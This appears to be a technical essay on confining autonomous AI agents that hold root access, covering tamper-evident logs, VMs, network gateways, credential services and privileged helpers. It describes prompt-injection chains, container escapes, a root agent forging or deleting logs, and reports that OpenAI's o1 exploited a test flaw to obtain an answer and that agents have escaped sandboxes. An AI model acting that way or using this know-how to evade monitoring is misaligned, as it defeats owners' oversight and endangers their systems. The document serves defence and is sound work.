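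Even then, the agent may be able to use a secret that it can't copy. Suppose an enclave holds the key the company uses to sign its software releases. A manipulated agent couldn't steal the key, but it could send the enclave a malicious release, and the enclave would sign it unless its code checked each request against a rule outside the agent's control. The enclave would still limit the damage, because the attacker couldn't sign any more releases once the owner had removed the agent.

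### The protections compared

In this table's rows for reduced capabilities, user namespaces and mandatory access control, "root" means a root process that the owner has confined with that mechanism. In the other rows, it means an unconfined root process.

| Protection | Enforcer | What root can still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | Kernel | Read and change nearly any file | Root is exempt or can change the permissions |
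| Approval prompts and policy files | Agent runtime | Change the policy or the runtime | The runtime is an ordinary program |
| Local monitoring and logs | Monitoring program, kernel | Stop the monitor and rewrite the logs | Root administers both |
| Reduced capabilities | Kernel | Use the remaining capabilities and change files it owns | Remaining powers may lead to the missing ones |
| User namespaces | Kernel | Administer the namespace | Root-to-root mappings and flaws in the shared kernel |
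| Mandatory access control | Kernel | Do whatever the policy allows | Broad policies, changes to the policy and kernel flaws |
| Kernel lockdown | Kernel | Read data, delete files and stop programs | Kernel flaws and startup without Secure Boot |
| System Integrity Protection | macOS kernel | Change user data and most third-party software | Flaws in exempt Apple programs |
| Secure Boot | Firmware | Do anything it could already do after startup | Old signed software with known flaws |
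| Measured boot | TPM and an outside verifier | Tamper after startup | It detects changes but doesn't prevent them |
| Windows VBS | Hypervisor and Secure Kernel | Control the main system and send requests to enclaves | Downgrades and badly designed enclaves |
| Hardware enclaves | Processor | Stop the enclave, supply its input and observe side effects | Side channels and flaws in the enclave's code |

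The protections that confine the agent's own process are the useful ones for the customer database. An enclave could keep the database's contents secret, but it couldn't stop root from deleting the database. Microsoft's SQL Always Encrypted uses an enclave this way, passing sensitive data only to a trusted client through an encrypted channel.

### A log that root can't rewrite unnoticed

Cryptography can also protect records written before an attacker gains root. In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, presented at a 1998 security conference, Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to do this that needs little computation. An attacker who captures the machine can't read the earlier log entries, and can't change or destroy them without detection.

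The method relies on a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that someone can compute for a message only if they have the right secret key. The server starts with a random key *k₁*, and the owner keeps a copy of it on another machine. In a simplified version, the server does the following for each entry *i*, with message *mᵢ*:

1. It computes the tag *tᵢ* = MAC(*kᵢ*, *mᵢ*) and stores it with the message.
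2. It computes the next key, *kᵢ₊₁* = H(*kᵢ*), where H is again a hash function that nobody can feasibly reverse.
3. It erases *kᵢ*.

Anyone who has a key can compute the later keys from it, but not the earlier ones. The full method also encrypts the entries and links them in a hash chain.

Suppose the update server writes two accurate entries one night, and the second records that the agent fetched some release notes. The notes contain a prompt injection that makes the agent create an administrator account for the attacker. The attacker, who then has root, finds *k₃* on the server and uses it to write a false third entry.

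| Entry | Message | Key for the tag | Key left on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00, nightly run started | *k₁* | *k₂* = H(*k₁*) |
| 2 | 02:04, release notes fetched | *k₂* | *k₃* = H(*k₂*) |
| 3 | 02:05, no accounts changed (false) | *k₃* | *k₄* = H(*k₃*) |

In the morning the owner computes *k₂* and *k₃* from the saved copy of *k₁* and checks the three tags. All three are correct, including the one on the false entry, because the attacker made that tag with the right key.

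The attacker might also try to hide where the injection came from by changing entry 2 to "no release notes fetched". The new message needs a new tag under *k₂*, but the server has erased that key and the attacker can't recover it from *k₃*. If the attacker keeps the old tag, it won't match the new message, and the owner's check will fail at entry 2.

Deleting entry 2 doesn't work much better, because the next entry would then need a tag under *k₂*, which the attacker can't produce. The attacker could cut the log off after entry 1 and write nothing more, but if every night's log had to end with a valid closing entry, the owner would notice.

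Kelsey later stated the main limitation in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). Such logs work only if the machine is uncompromised when it writes them. This matters a great deal for an agent that has root from the start, because it could copy the current key long before it does any visible harm. If an injection had made the agent copy a key a week earlier, the attacker could forge every entry since then. Copies of old keys in a backup or snapshot would cause the same problem.

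The owner can get more from the method by timing the log entries carefully. If the runtime records outside text before passing it to the model, the log will contain the injection before the agent can act on it. If the runtime also records each command and replaces the key before the shell starts, the log will contain the first harmful command too, though later entries may be false. This order helps only while the runtime is uncompromised, and the log would still miss the actions of a malicious script inside a skill if the runtime never sees them.

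Checking the log creates a smaller problem, because anyone who has the early key to verify the tags can also forge them. In their patent for the method, Schneier and Kelsey describe a version in which a partly trusted person can read and verify entries but can't change them without detection. Kelsey credited Jason Holt with a version based on digital signatures, which Kelsey considered far more practical. With signatures, an auditor can check the log without being able to write entries.

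An attacker with root can still delete the whole log. The owner would know that something had happened but not what, unless another machine had a copy.

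## Giving the agent root inside a separate machine

Few protections on a machine hold against root, so many designers no longer try to restrain the agent there. They accept that it controls everything in its environment and defend a boundary beneath or outside that environment. Typically the agent gets root in a guest virtual machine, and systems outside the guest control which addresses, credentials and backups it can reach.

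Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) advises companies to treat OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and to keep it off ordinary workstations. For companies that still want to evaluate the agent, Microsoft recommends a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer, with accounts and data that exist only for that purpose. It also recommends limiting outbound connections, monitoring the agent continuously and being ready to rebuild the machine. Microsoft assumes that an agent able to browse the web and install extensions will eventually process something malicious.

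The owner of the update server can't apply this advice directly, because the agent's job is to change the server itself. The owner could run the whole server as a guest, which protects the host and its other guests but leaves the agent and the customer database on the same machine. Alternatively, the owner could give the agent a guest with a copy of the website's software and no customer data. The agent would install and test updates there, and a person or a separate program would apply the approved ones to the real server.

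### A disposable guest

The owner starts a disposable guest from a clean image and deletes it after one job, which limits how long damage lasts. If Shlegeris's agent had broken the boot settings of a disposable guest, he would have started another. Deleting the guest also removes any program an attacker has hidden in it.

Giving the agent root inside a separate virtual machine works only if nothing harmful carries over to the next one, but most agents need to keep some data. VentureBeat's *How to test OpenClaw without giving an autonomous agent shell access* describes a version of OpenClaw that Cloudflare designed to run in a small virtual machine. The machine shuts down when the task ends, but separate storage keeps data between restarts. The setup in Microsoft's *Hardening OpenClaw on AKS*, a guide to running the agent in Microsoft's cloud, also stores conversation history and configuration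 files outside the virtual machine. If a prompt injection has altered the agent's stored memory, the next virtual machine will load the altered version.

Microsoft therefore tells owners to review the agent's saved instructions for unexpected rules and newly trusted sources, in addition to reinstalling regularly. It also distinguishes between backing up OpenClaw's workspace folder, which holds the agent's working state without its credentials, and backing up the full OpenClaw directory, which also includes tokens. Restoring the full directory is easier but may bring back credentials that an attacker has already copied.

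Deleting the guest can't undo what the agent has already sent out. A manipulated agent might have emailed private data to a stranger, or added a backdoor to an update that the owner then installed on the real server.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container is a group of ordinary processes, and the kernel limits what they can see of files, other processes and the network. All containers on a host share its kernel, so an attacker who exploits a kernel flaw can take over the host and every other container. Unmitigated Risk's *The Rise of the Accidental Insider and the AI Attacker* concludes that namespaces, the kernel feature behind containers, "are not a security boundary".

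A Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail let an ordinary account alter the kernel's cached copies of files that the account could only read. The flaw dated from a 2017 version of the kernel and affected most Linux distributions, according to the University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Im showed in *Copy Fail* (2026) that an attacker could use it to get from a container to root on the host.

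A virtual machine has its own kernel, which handles system calls from the programs inside it. The guest can affect the host only through the hypervisor and its virtual devices. Copy Fail would have given an attacker control of the guest, which an agent with root there already has. To reach the host, the attacker would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or its devices, or an unsafe connection set up between guest and host.

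Hypervisors do have such flaws, and root in the guest makes them easier to exploit. An agent with root can load its own code into the guest's kernel and send any input to the virtual devices. Without root, it would first have to take over that kernel, which gives the owner an extra barrier.

Two newer designs fall between an ordinary container and a full virtual machine. Google's gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and handles them in a separate process that has only limited access to the host's kernel. Amazon's Firecracker runs small virtual machines, often called microVMs. It provides only six virtual devices, according to the coding-tool company Augment Code, which leaves less code for a guest to attack.

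| Arrangement | Kernel that handles the agent's system calls | What an escape requires | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | A flaw in the host's kernel or an unsafe setting | Low |
| gVisor | A separate process | A flaw in that process and a way past the limits on it | 10–30% on work heavy in input and output |
| Firecracker microVM | The guest's own | A flaw in the hypervisor or its few devices | Boots within 125 ms, uses about 5 MiB of extra memory and loses under 5% of processor speed |
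| Full virtual machine | The guest's own | A flaw in the hypervisor or its many devices | High |

The gVisor figure comes from the personal blog tianpan.co (2026), which reports almost no overhead for work that is mostly computation. The Firecracker figures come from its own specification, as Augment Code reports it. Anthropic rates the overhead of containers as low but rates all virtual machines, including Firecracker, as high. The disagreement may come from what each source counts. The 125 ms covers only the time until the guest's first program starts, not the time to load the agent and its tools, and the 5 MiB excludes the memory the guest itself uses. A few extra seconds would hardly matter for an agent that runs once a night.

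Microsoft's guide to OpenClaw uses Kata Containers, which runs each container or group of containers in a microVM that administrators can manage like an ordinary container. To demonstrate the isolation, Microsoft tries to read the host's files through the guest's process list and gets an error. This is weak evidence, because an ordinary container normally has its own process list too, so the same attempt would fail there. The guide says that an attacker who escapes the container would still have to break through the hypervisor, which is more accurate than its later claim that the attacker has "nothing to escape to".

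McKerchar says in *Inside the lethal trifecta* that agents have escaped from sandboxes, both when told to and because they couldn't finish a task inside. He doesn't say how often this happens.

### How OpenClaw's sandbox settings undid its isolation

An agent can escape through a container's settings as well as through a flaw in the kernel or the hypervisor. Microsoft lists several settings that can give a container direct control of its host, such as those that attach the host's folders or hardware devices to it. OpenClaw let its agent influence such settings.

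OpenClaw's optional sandbox runs the agent's tools in a container created by Docker. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that only the operator could have written them. A malicious plugin, an altered settings file or an agent session with access to the stored settings could also have changed them.

The most dangerous change gave the container access to Docker's control service on the host. Programs in the container could use it to start a second container with full privileges and the host's files attached. Other changes could put the container on the host's own network or turn off two of the kernel's restrictions on it, all with Docker and the kernel working as designed.

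The developers added a 208-line module that checks these settings before Docker receives them. It rejects settings that would attach certain host folders, Docker's control service, or any parent folder that contains them. It resolves links and other indirect forms of a path before comparing the path with its list of blocked paths. The whole repair added 691 lines of code and removed six. Suwansathit and colleagues infer that OpenClaw had relied entirely on Docker's defaults for isolation.

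The repair also has a weakness, because it blocks only a list of known dangerous folders. The list printed in the paper includes root's home folder but not ordinary users' home folders, which often contain private keys. OpenClaw's developers later gave up this approach in their settings guard, after failing to keep a list of forbidden settings up to date.

Suwansathit and colleagues counted 39 security advisories about the container boundary, including the one for this flaw. Two were critical. Another advisory concerned the opposite direction, access into the sandbox from outside. OpenClaw had exposed the sandbox's graphical desktop, without a login, to anyone who could reach it over the network.

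A virtual machine would be just as weak if the agent could edit its settings. The owner has to keep the guest's settings somewhere the guest can't write, and the program that applies them must not take instructions from the agent. An older OpenAI model, o1, exploited a mistake of this sort during a hacking test. According to Unmitigated Risk, it used a vulnerability to start a new container with an altered command, which gave it the answer it was supposed to find by other means.

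### Where Claude Code and Codex run commands

Anthropic and OpenAI each offer a lightweight sandbox on the user's computer and a separate environment in the cloud. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describe them as follows.

| Product | Where commands run | What the commands can do |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with its built-in sandbox | The user's computer | Use the files and network addresses that the sandbox permits |
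| Claude Code cloud session | A virtual machine that Anthropic manages | Act within the guest and reach a list of permitted addresses |
| Codex on the user's computer | The user's computer | Write to the project's folder, with no network access by default |
| Codex cloud | A container that OpenAI manages | Act within the container, offline by default once setup is complete |

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The tools that read and edit files run outside it under separate permission rules, and extensions run outside it without such restrictions. For unattended work, Anthropic therefore advises users to run the whole agent inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime. It also warns that an agent in this runtime may be able to write to some of Claude Code's configuration files. The agent could then leave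 instructions that run outside the sandbox the next time the user starts Claude Code, which is much the same problem as OpenClaw's.

Neither company requires root for this work. Claude Code doesn't allow permission prompts to be skipped when it runs as root, even inside a container or virtual machine. Root is less dangerous in a disposable guest, but that doesn't justify granting it when the task doesn't need it.

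### A network gateway

A network gateway forwards the guest's traffic only if the destination is on a permitted list. It can stop a manipulated agent from sending files to an attacker's server or downloading malware from one. Anthropic argues that restrictions on files and on the network depend on each other. Without network limits, an agent can send out any file it can read, and without file limits, it can change whatever enforces the network rules.

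All of the guest's traffic must pass through the gateway, which has to run outside the guest because root can turn off a firewall inside it. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a gateway policy for the company's own staff. The policy permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval before the agent contacts an unfamiliar one.

Such a list doesn't stop harmful traffic that passes through permitted sites. Anthropic says the default list for its cloud sessions includes the main public sources of software packages. The update agent would need the same sources, and the malicious version of Axios came from one of them, so a gateway would have let the library through. The gateway could still have blocked the remote-control program that the library then tried to download, if that program came from an unlisted address.

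Gateways also differ in how closely they examine traffic. The one built into Claude Code checks the name of the requested site but doesn't decrypt the connection, according to Anthropic. It therefore can't distinguish a download from an upload of customer records to the same site. In an example from Nvidia, the gateway lets the agent read from the code-hosting service GitHub but blocks it from writing there, whatever credential the agent presents.

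Attackers may also control what a permitted domain name points to. A name on the list could lead to a public server one moment and a machine on the owner's private network the next. OpenAI says Codex checks for this but can't rule it out, and recommends an additional control at a lower level of the network for anyone who expects such attacks.

Owners can weaken the isolation themselves by passing text from the agent to their own machine. When the gateway in Nvidia's example blocks a request, the tutorial tells the user to paste the agent's explanation into a second agent on the user's own machine, which then updates the policy. If an attacker controlled the first agent, the explanation could contain a prompt injection aimed at the second. It would be safer for the user to read the gateway's own record of the blocked request and change the rule by hand.

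A strict list also makes an agent less useful. McKerchar notes that a short list doesn't work for an agent that does research or connects to new services, and that maintaining lists for many agents takes considerable effort. The update agent is an easier case because its software sources rarely change.

### A credential service

A credential service keeps passwords and keys outside the guest and uses them on the agent's behalf. Anthropic does this for GitHub. The user's GitHub credentials never enter the cloud session's virtual machine, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes what happens when the agent uploads code:

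1. The program in the guest contacts the credential service with a limited credential made for this purpose.
2. The service checks this credential and the request itself, for example whether the upload goes to the one branch of the project that the user has chosen.
3. The service attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

An attacker who takes over the guest can't copy the GitHub token and use it from elsewhere. Once the owner shuts the guest down and cancels the limited credential, the attacker no longer has access through this route.

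Until then, the agent can make any request that the service accepts. The service is a potential confused deputy, so checking the branch is as important as hiding the token. If the service attached the token to every request, the agent could overwrite any branch that the user could.

A carelessly designed service could even reveal the secret. If it attaches the credential to a request for any address the agent chooses, the agent can have the credential sent to an attacker's server. To prevent this, McKerchar recommends fixed-format tools, where the agent chooses an operation and a few values, and the service supplies the address and the rest of the request. He found no single project that offered this in full. The drawback is that someone has to define every operation in advance.

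The guest usually has to keep some credential that identifies it to the service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* says that code written by the agent can read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI. OpenAI limits the damage by making that key useless for anything else.

### Logs and backups on another system

Even a forward-secure log needs a copy on another system, because root can delete the original. UiPath's *Safer defaults for enterprise OpenClaw deployments* describes a virtual machine for OpenClaw that continuously sends all its logs to separate cloud storage.

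The guest must be able to add records to the log storage but not change or delete them. If the credential that uploads the logs can also erase them, an agent with root can find it and delete the logs. The guest also has to send records quickly. Codex can send its records to another system, but this is off by default. It sends events in batches and sends any remainder when it shuts down. An agent with root could kill Codex before it sends the last batch, which might contain the records the owner most needs.

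After a takeover, anything the guest reports about itself may be false. The gateway and the credential service can keep their own records, which the agent cannot edit. The gateway's record might show a large upload at 02:07 even if the guest's log shows no activity for that minute. But neither system would record changes the agent made to files inside the guest.

The same rule about deletion applies to backups. A backup server can fetch copies from the guest, or the hypervisor can snapshot the guest's whole disk, without giving the agent any rights over the copies. These backups protect against an agent that wipes the disk. They help less with damage that nobody notices, because each new backup includes it, and the owner then also has to choose which backup to restore.

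### Cutting off the remote model

When the model runs on another company's computers, the owner can stop it from choosing further commands by canceling the runtime's key with the model provider or blocking the provider's address at the gateway. The agent can't reverse either step with root in the guest. Microsoft advises companies to plan to isolate the agent's machine quickly and cancel its tokens.

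Cutting off the model doesn't stop programs that are already running. Scripts the agent started would continue, as would tasks it had scheduled and any remote-control program an attacker had installed. The runtime might also switch to another model provider if the gateway permits that provider's address and the guest holds a working key. Anyone who had copied credentials for accounts on other services could still use them.

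To stop those programs as well, the owner can have the hypervisor pause the whole guest, which also preserves its memory for an investigation. The owner should still cancel the agent's other credentials. Both steps can do damage if they interrupt an update, so they are easier to use on a disposable guest than on the real server.

### Assuming that the agent process is fully compromised

*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the assumption of full compromise to a whole operating system. Its threat model includes an attacker who can run any code inside the agent's process and will try to escape, reach other systems or misuse permitted operations. It does not assume that the model will recognise malicious instructions.

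The trusted components are the hardware's isolation, a very small kernel, standard cryptography, and the policies and human approvals that come from a separate management system. Before the agent starts, someone must declare which documents, network addresses and kinds of operation the task needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only those operations. The agent can't open arbitrary files, make arbitrary connections or start arbitrary programs, because the environment has no functions for doing so. A gateway holds all the credentials and carries out the permitted requests.

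This is much more restrictive than putting a root agent in a guest, since the agent would no longer control a general-purpose machine. It would also lose much of its usefulness. Ordinary software wouldn't run in this environment without changes, and the update agent couldn't run a package's installation script unless someone had first made that step an approved operation.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues call AgenticOS a "conceptual architecture" and report no working version or tests, so their claim that the design removes the usual routes of escape rests on reasoning about its structure. They acknowledge remaining problems. An attacker could combine permitted operations, for example by reading a confidential document, summarising it and sending the summary to a permitted address. The system would track where data came from and ask a person to approve risky combinations, but an agent could still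 leak a little information through the timing or length of its messages. The component that checks requests would also be more complex than the kernel, and an error there could let harmful requests through.

### Production credentials inside the guest

Suppose the owner of the update server gives the agent a disposable virtual machine but gets tired of applying the tested updates by hand. The owner then stores a key in the virtual machine that lets the agent log in to the real server as root. Later, the agent reads a malicious release note, logs in with the key and deletes the customer database.

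Every part of the isolation could have worked correctly. The hypervisor kept the agent off the host, and the gateway allowed the connection because the real server was on its list. Moving the key to a credential service would have prevented its theft but not the deletion, unless the service also restricted what the agent could do after logging in. As McKerchar points out, a sandbox does not protect against misuse of the tools and credentials the agent needs for its work.

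A virtual machine isolates an agent from the host, but an agent that holds production credentials can still use them to reach production systems. Microsoft's guidance therefore asks for dedicated accounts and non-sensitive data as well as a separate machine. Sophos' *The OpenClaw experiment is a warning shot for enterprise AI security* likewise accepts OpenClaw only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data.

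## Running the agent without root, and what remains exposed

The owner who stored a root login in the disposable guest wanted to get the tested updates onto the real server without applying them by hand. The agent can do that without root if it runs on the server under an ordinary account and calls a helper program that has root to install each update. The kernel then blocks the agent if it tries to open the customer database or stop the monitoring program itself. A prompt injection can still misuse anything the account can access and any operation the helper will perform.

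### A separate account, a helper and temporary rights

The agent should have its own account. An agent that shares the owner's account can read the owner's mail and keys, and the audit records show the same user ID for both. With a separate account, the owner can choose which files the agent may read, see which changes it made, and disable its access without locking anyone else out. The account must not be able to become root through sudo, or the agent could bypass these restrictions.

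The helper's code and settings belong in folders that the agent can't write to. On the update server, the helper might offer four actions: refresh the list of available packages, install a new version of a listed package, restart the web server, and report which versions are installed. The agent sends the name of an action and a few values, never a command for the helper to run.

The owner can narrow this further by making rights temporary. The helper could accept installation requests only between 02:00 and 04:00, or install a particular version only after a person has approved it, with the approval expiring the next morning. Withdrawing a right prevents later misuse but doesn't undo what the agent has already done. An agent with full root for ten minutes could leave behind a program that starts as root every night, even after the agent loses root. Temporary rights are therefore most useful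 when they are also narrow.

### One package update through the helper

Suppose the web server's developers release a security fix. The agent runs under an account called *updater*, and the update goes as follows.

1. The agent reads the release notes and sends the helper a request with three values: the action "install", the name of the package and the new version number.
2. The helper asks the kernel which account sent the request and refuses any account other than *updater*.
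3. The helper looks for the package on the owner's list. It also checks that the version is newer than the installed one, because an older version could bring back a repaired flaw.
4. The helper builds the installation command itself. It takes the download source from a settings file that only root can change, and the package manager checks the package's signature.
5. The package manager installs the files as root and runs the package's own installation script.
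6. The helper restarts the web server, records the request and the result in a log that *updater* can't change, and tells the agent whether the installation succeeded.

If the release notes contain an instruction for AI agents to create an extra administrator account, the agent may still try to follow it. But the helper has no action for creating accounts, and the kernel blocks the agent from creating one directly.

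A malicious package release like the Axios one could still pass all of these checks, and its installation script would run as root. A manipulated agent could also report every night that no updates are available, leaving a known flaw open for weeks, so the owner needs another way to check which versions are installed.

### How a loosely written rule gives root back

The helper has root, so a rule that lets the agent choose what the helper runs also gives the agent root. The rules in this table look reasonable for a maintenance job.

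| Loosely written rule | What the agent gains | Narrower rule |
|---|---|---|
| Install any package file the agent supplies | Root, because the package's installation script runs as root | Install only listed packages from the owner's source |
| Pass the agent's options on to the package manager | Possibly root, because some options change which programs or settings it uses | The helper sets every option |
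| Run any script in the maintenance folder | Root, if the agent can write to that folder | Only root can write to the folder |
| Replace the web server's settings file | Possibly root, because the settings can determine what the server loads while it starts as root | Change only named values within fixed limits |

Professional developers make this mistake too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a proprietary coding assistant that could run only permitted commands. The IBM team still got it to run arbitrary code because some of those commands can start other programs. The developers had built the list from commands the assistant often used in benchmark tests, which showed that the commands were useful but didn't reveal everything they could do.

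A rule also has to restrict the values passed to a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) reviews eleven attacks on agents. In one, Claude Code let a common network-testing command run without approval, whatever address the model gave it. An injected instruction could make the model put a stolen key into that address, and the attacker would receive the key when the computer looked the address up.

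A narrow helper is less convenient for the owner. If a new version of the web server needs a settings change that the helper doesn't offer, the agent can only report the problem and wait for a person. After this happens a few times, the owner may be tempted to add a general action that runs any command, which would give the agent root again.

### Agent accounts on Windows

Microsoft is building separate accounts for agents into Windows. Its *Preparing for what's next* (2025) commits the company to giving these accounts minimal permissions and access only to resources the user explicitly grants. Agents must also be signed by a trusted source, so Microsoft can block an agent by revoking its signature.

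Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the agent workspace as a separate Windows session with its own desktop. Microsoft says this is more efficient for common operations than a full virtual machine. In June 2026 the feature was still a preview and off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, which enables it for everyone who uses the device.

One of Microsoft's principles is that an agent must not have more rights, including administrative rights, than the user who started it. This would rule out the company assistant in Goel's scenario, which has wider access than the employees who use it. It would still allow an administrator to run an agent with administrator rights. But Microsoft also asks for least privilege, with permissions that are "granular, specific and time bound", which would normally rule out such an agent.

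Another principle is that an agent should answer only to the owner it acts for, with no special access for administrators or the system account. In a company, this would stop an IT administrator from directing an employee's agent. But this is an aim, and it is hard to enforce because an administrator on an ordinary Windows machine can take over programs that run under other accounts. Microsoft would have to put the agent, or at least its secrets, somewhere administrators can't reach, such as an enclave. The principle protects the agent from the administrator, whereas the owner of the update server mainly needs protection from the agent.

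The workspace leaves much of a user's data exposed. An agent can request access to six folders in the user's profile: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. Early previews gave agents read and write access to all six as soon as someone turned the feature on. In later previews, Windows asks the user first, and the user can set each agent's access to always allow, ask every time or never allow. Agents can also use any folder that all signed-in users can access and any program installed for everyone. A manipulated agent with access to Documents could therefore delete the files there without leaving the workspace that Microsoft has committed to defending.

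Windows also has something like a privileged helper, Microsoft's System Settings connector, which is in public preview. An agent can use it to switch to dark mode or troubleshoot a problem without being able to change everything an administrator can. Its safety depends on which settings it covers. Companies face the same question about agents that use online services under their own accounts, and Microsoft has begun previewing tools for managing these agents in Agent 365.

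### Administrator Protection and the consent prompt

Instead of writing a helper, an owner could keep the agent's account limited and approve each administrative step at a prompt. With Administrator Protection, Microsoft is trying to make such a prompt a security boundary on Windows. A January 2026 analysis by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, shows how hard this is.

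The existing prompt, User Account Control, is a weak barrier. When an administrator approves an elevation, the elevated program gains rights but still runs under the same account as the user's ordinary programs. It shares the user's folders and settings with them, so malware without administrator rights can alter what an elevated program will use. Since Windows 7, some of Microsoft's own programs have also elevated themselves without a prompt. One public collection lists 81 techniques for gaining administrator rights despite User Account Control, and some still work silently on the latest Windows 11.

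Administrator Protection in Windows uses a hidden second account, with its own folders and settings, for administrative work. According to Microsoft's *Administrator protection*, Windows creates an administrator access token for each task and discards it when the task ends, and no program gains administrator rights without the user's approval.

Microsoft invited a Google Project Zero researcher to examine the feature before its release, and the researcher reported nine ways to gain administrator rights silently. Several were old problems inherited from User Account Control. The most interesting resulted from five separate Windows behaviours, none of them an obvious bug and one of them a security measure that Microsoft had added against a similar attack. Because Windows now created a new login session for each elevation, a limited program could interfere with that session before the elevated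 program opened its first file. The researcher had known part of this for years but had found no practical use for it, because under User Account Control an administrator's program had always used the session first.

Microsoft fixed all nine, some before the release and the rest in later updates. It then disabled Administrator Protection on 1 December 2025 because of a compatibility problem, which Project Zero thinks is unlikely to be related. In March 2026, Microsoft announced that the feature was returning to preview builds (*Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)*). A forum tutorial by Brink, *Enable or Disable Administrator Protection for Admin Approval Mode in Windows 11*, describes it as off by default and available through a company's management tools.

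Even if the boundary holds, it protects the machine only until someone approves a request for administrator rights. Google Project Zero notes that users may learn little about what will be done with those rights from the program name in a prompt, and expects malware to keep getting them by pressing users to accept. Agents make this worse by asking often. Morph, a company that sells coding tools, reports in *claude --dangerously-skip-permissions* (2026) that Anthropic found Claude Code's users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but a harmful request would arrive among many harmless ones. The update agent also works at 02:00, when nobody is there to review its requests.

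The Project Zero researcher would have preferred Windows to grant specific extra rights for certain tasks, and suspects that Microsoft didn't do this because it wanted to stay compatible with existing programs. A privileged helper provides roughly this kind of limited access for one job.

Claude Code refuses to run as root when its permission prompts are switched off. Morph says that this restriction also applies when the program is started through sudo, and that there is an undocumented way around it. The restriction prevents an obvious mistake, but an agent started from an ordinary account may still be able to use sudo itself.

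### Why policies for agents are hard to write

The helper on the update server is fairly easy to design because the job is the same every night. For a general-purpose agent, someone has to decide on the right permissions for each new task.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare this with an app for Android phones. The developer knows what the app is for and chooses its permissions in advance, and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no such developer or code, only a request in ordinary language. If a user asks an agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the right policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. Nobody could have written this policy before the user made the request.

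The user might then ask for a summary of the same issue. By now the agent has read text from strangers, and if a model chooses the new permissions based on the whole conversation, that text can influence its choice. Clearing the conversation first prevents this, but the agent loses what it has learned.

The policy also has to apply at a level where actions have a recognisable meaning. An agent that operates a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't easily distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. The research system ceLLMate instead applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to the site, which show the difference.

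Christodorescu and colleagues don't expect using a model as the guard to solve this, because a model that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests still leaves 1% for an attacker to find. They also warn against letting an agent change its own policy. In one of their cases, an injected instruction made the coding agent Amp add commands to the list it could run without approval. This is a reason to let only root write to the helper's list on the update server.

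### AgentGuardian's learned policies

If people can't write a policy for every task, a program might learn one from the agent's normal behavior. In *AgentGuardian*, Abaev, Klimov and colleagues (2026) recorded an agent during a trial period that they assumed was free of malicious activity. Their system then built a graph of the order of the agent's tool calls, so that it could reject any sequence it hadn't seen. It also grouped similar tool inputs, turned each group into a general text pattern, and set limits on things such as time of day and input length.

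The team tested this on two applications, a research assistant and an IT support agent. It generated 100 legitimate inputs for each, used 60 to learn the policy and kept 40 for testing, then added 10 misleading inputs that broke the policy.

| Application | Violations caught | Legitimate runs wrongly rejected | Legitimate runs that failed through model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 10 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
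| IT support | 8 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Total | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |

In the cases in the last column, the model had invented file names or proposed irrelevant tools, and the policy flagged every one. Abaev and colleagues don't count these as false rejections, which is fair, but the user still didn't get the task done. Of the 80 legitimate runs, 14 were rejected or failed. When the team replaced GPT-4.1 with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, failures through model error rose from 6 to 37.

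The policy missed two of the twenty violations, but twenty is too small a sample to establish its miss rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%, and a real attacker would choose inputs that the policy allows.

With only ten examples, the policies' patterns accepted practically any text, while 60 examples produced much stricter ones. Even so, one rule printed in the paper limits an agent to text files in two folders, according to its caption, but its pattern also matches any text file whose path contains no spaces. A person reviewing the policy could easily miss this.

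A learned policy also suits routine work better than emergencies. If the update agent never updated the encryption library during the trial, the policy might block an urgent fix to that library. The owner could extend the trial, but that would make it harder to defend the assumption that nothing malicious happens during it.

### Writes that look identical to the operating system

An agent that runs without root and uses a well-designed helper still has to write its own memory. An attacker who can influence what the agent writes there may control what it does in later runs. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* tests how well an operating system can protect this self-state when the agent has an ordinary account.

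The paper gives an exact condition for when it can't. Let *a* be an operation on a self-state file that an attacker has induced, and *ℓ* a legitimate operation on the same file. A defence receives only certain information about each operation, written *π(a)* and *π(ℓ)*. This consists of the account, the file, the kind of operation and details such as the change in size. If

*π(a) = π(ℓ)*

then a defence that decides on this information alone must treat both operations in the same way. It has to allow both or block both.

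For example, the update agent might add the line "Use mirror A, B is slow" to its memory after a slow download. An attacker who runs mirror B might inject an instruction that makes the agent write "Use mirror B, A is slow" instead. Both lines come from the same account, go into the same file and have the same length.

The condition depends on the information available to the defence. A program that read the line and had a record of who ran each mirror could tell the two apart. The paper also doesn't claim that every attack resembles a legitimate write. For example, a deletion would stand out if the agent never normally deletes its instructions.

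The team ran a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux for coding, research, operations and general assistance. They used 176 clean runs to train the detectors and held back another 60 to measure false alarms. In 32 of those 60, the agent legitimately changed its self-state.

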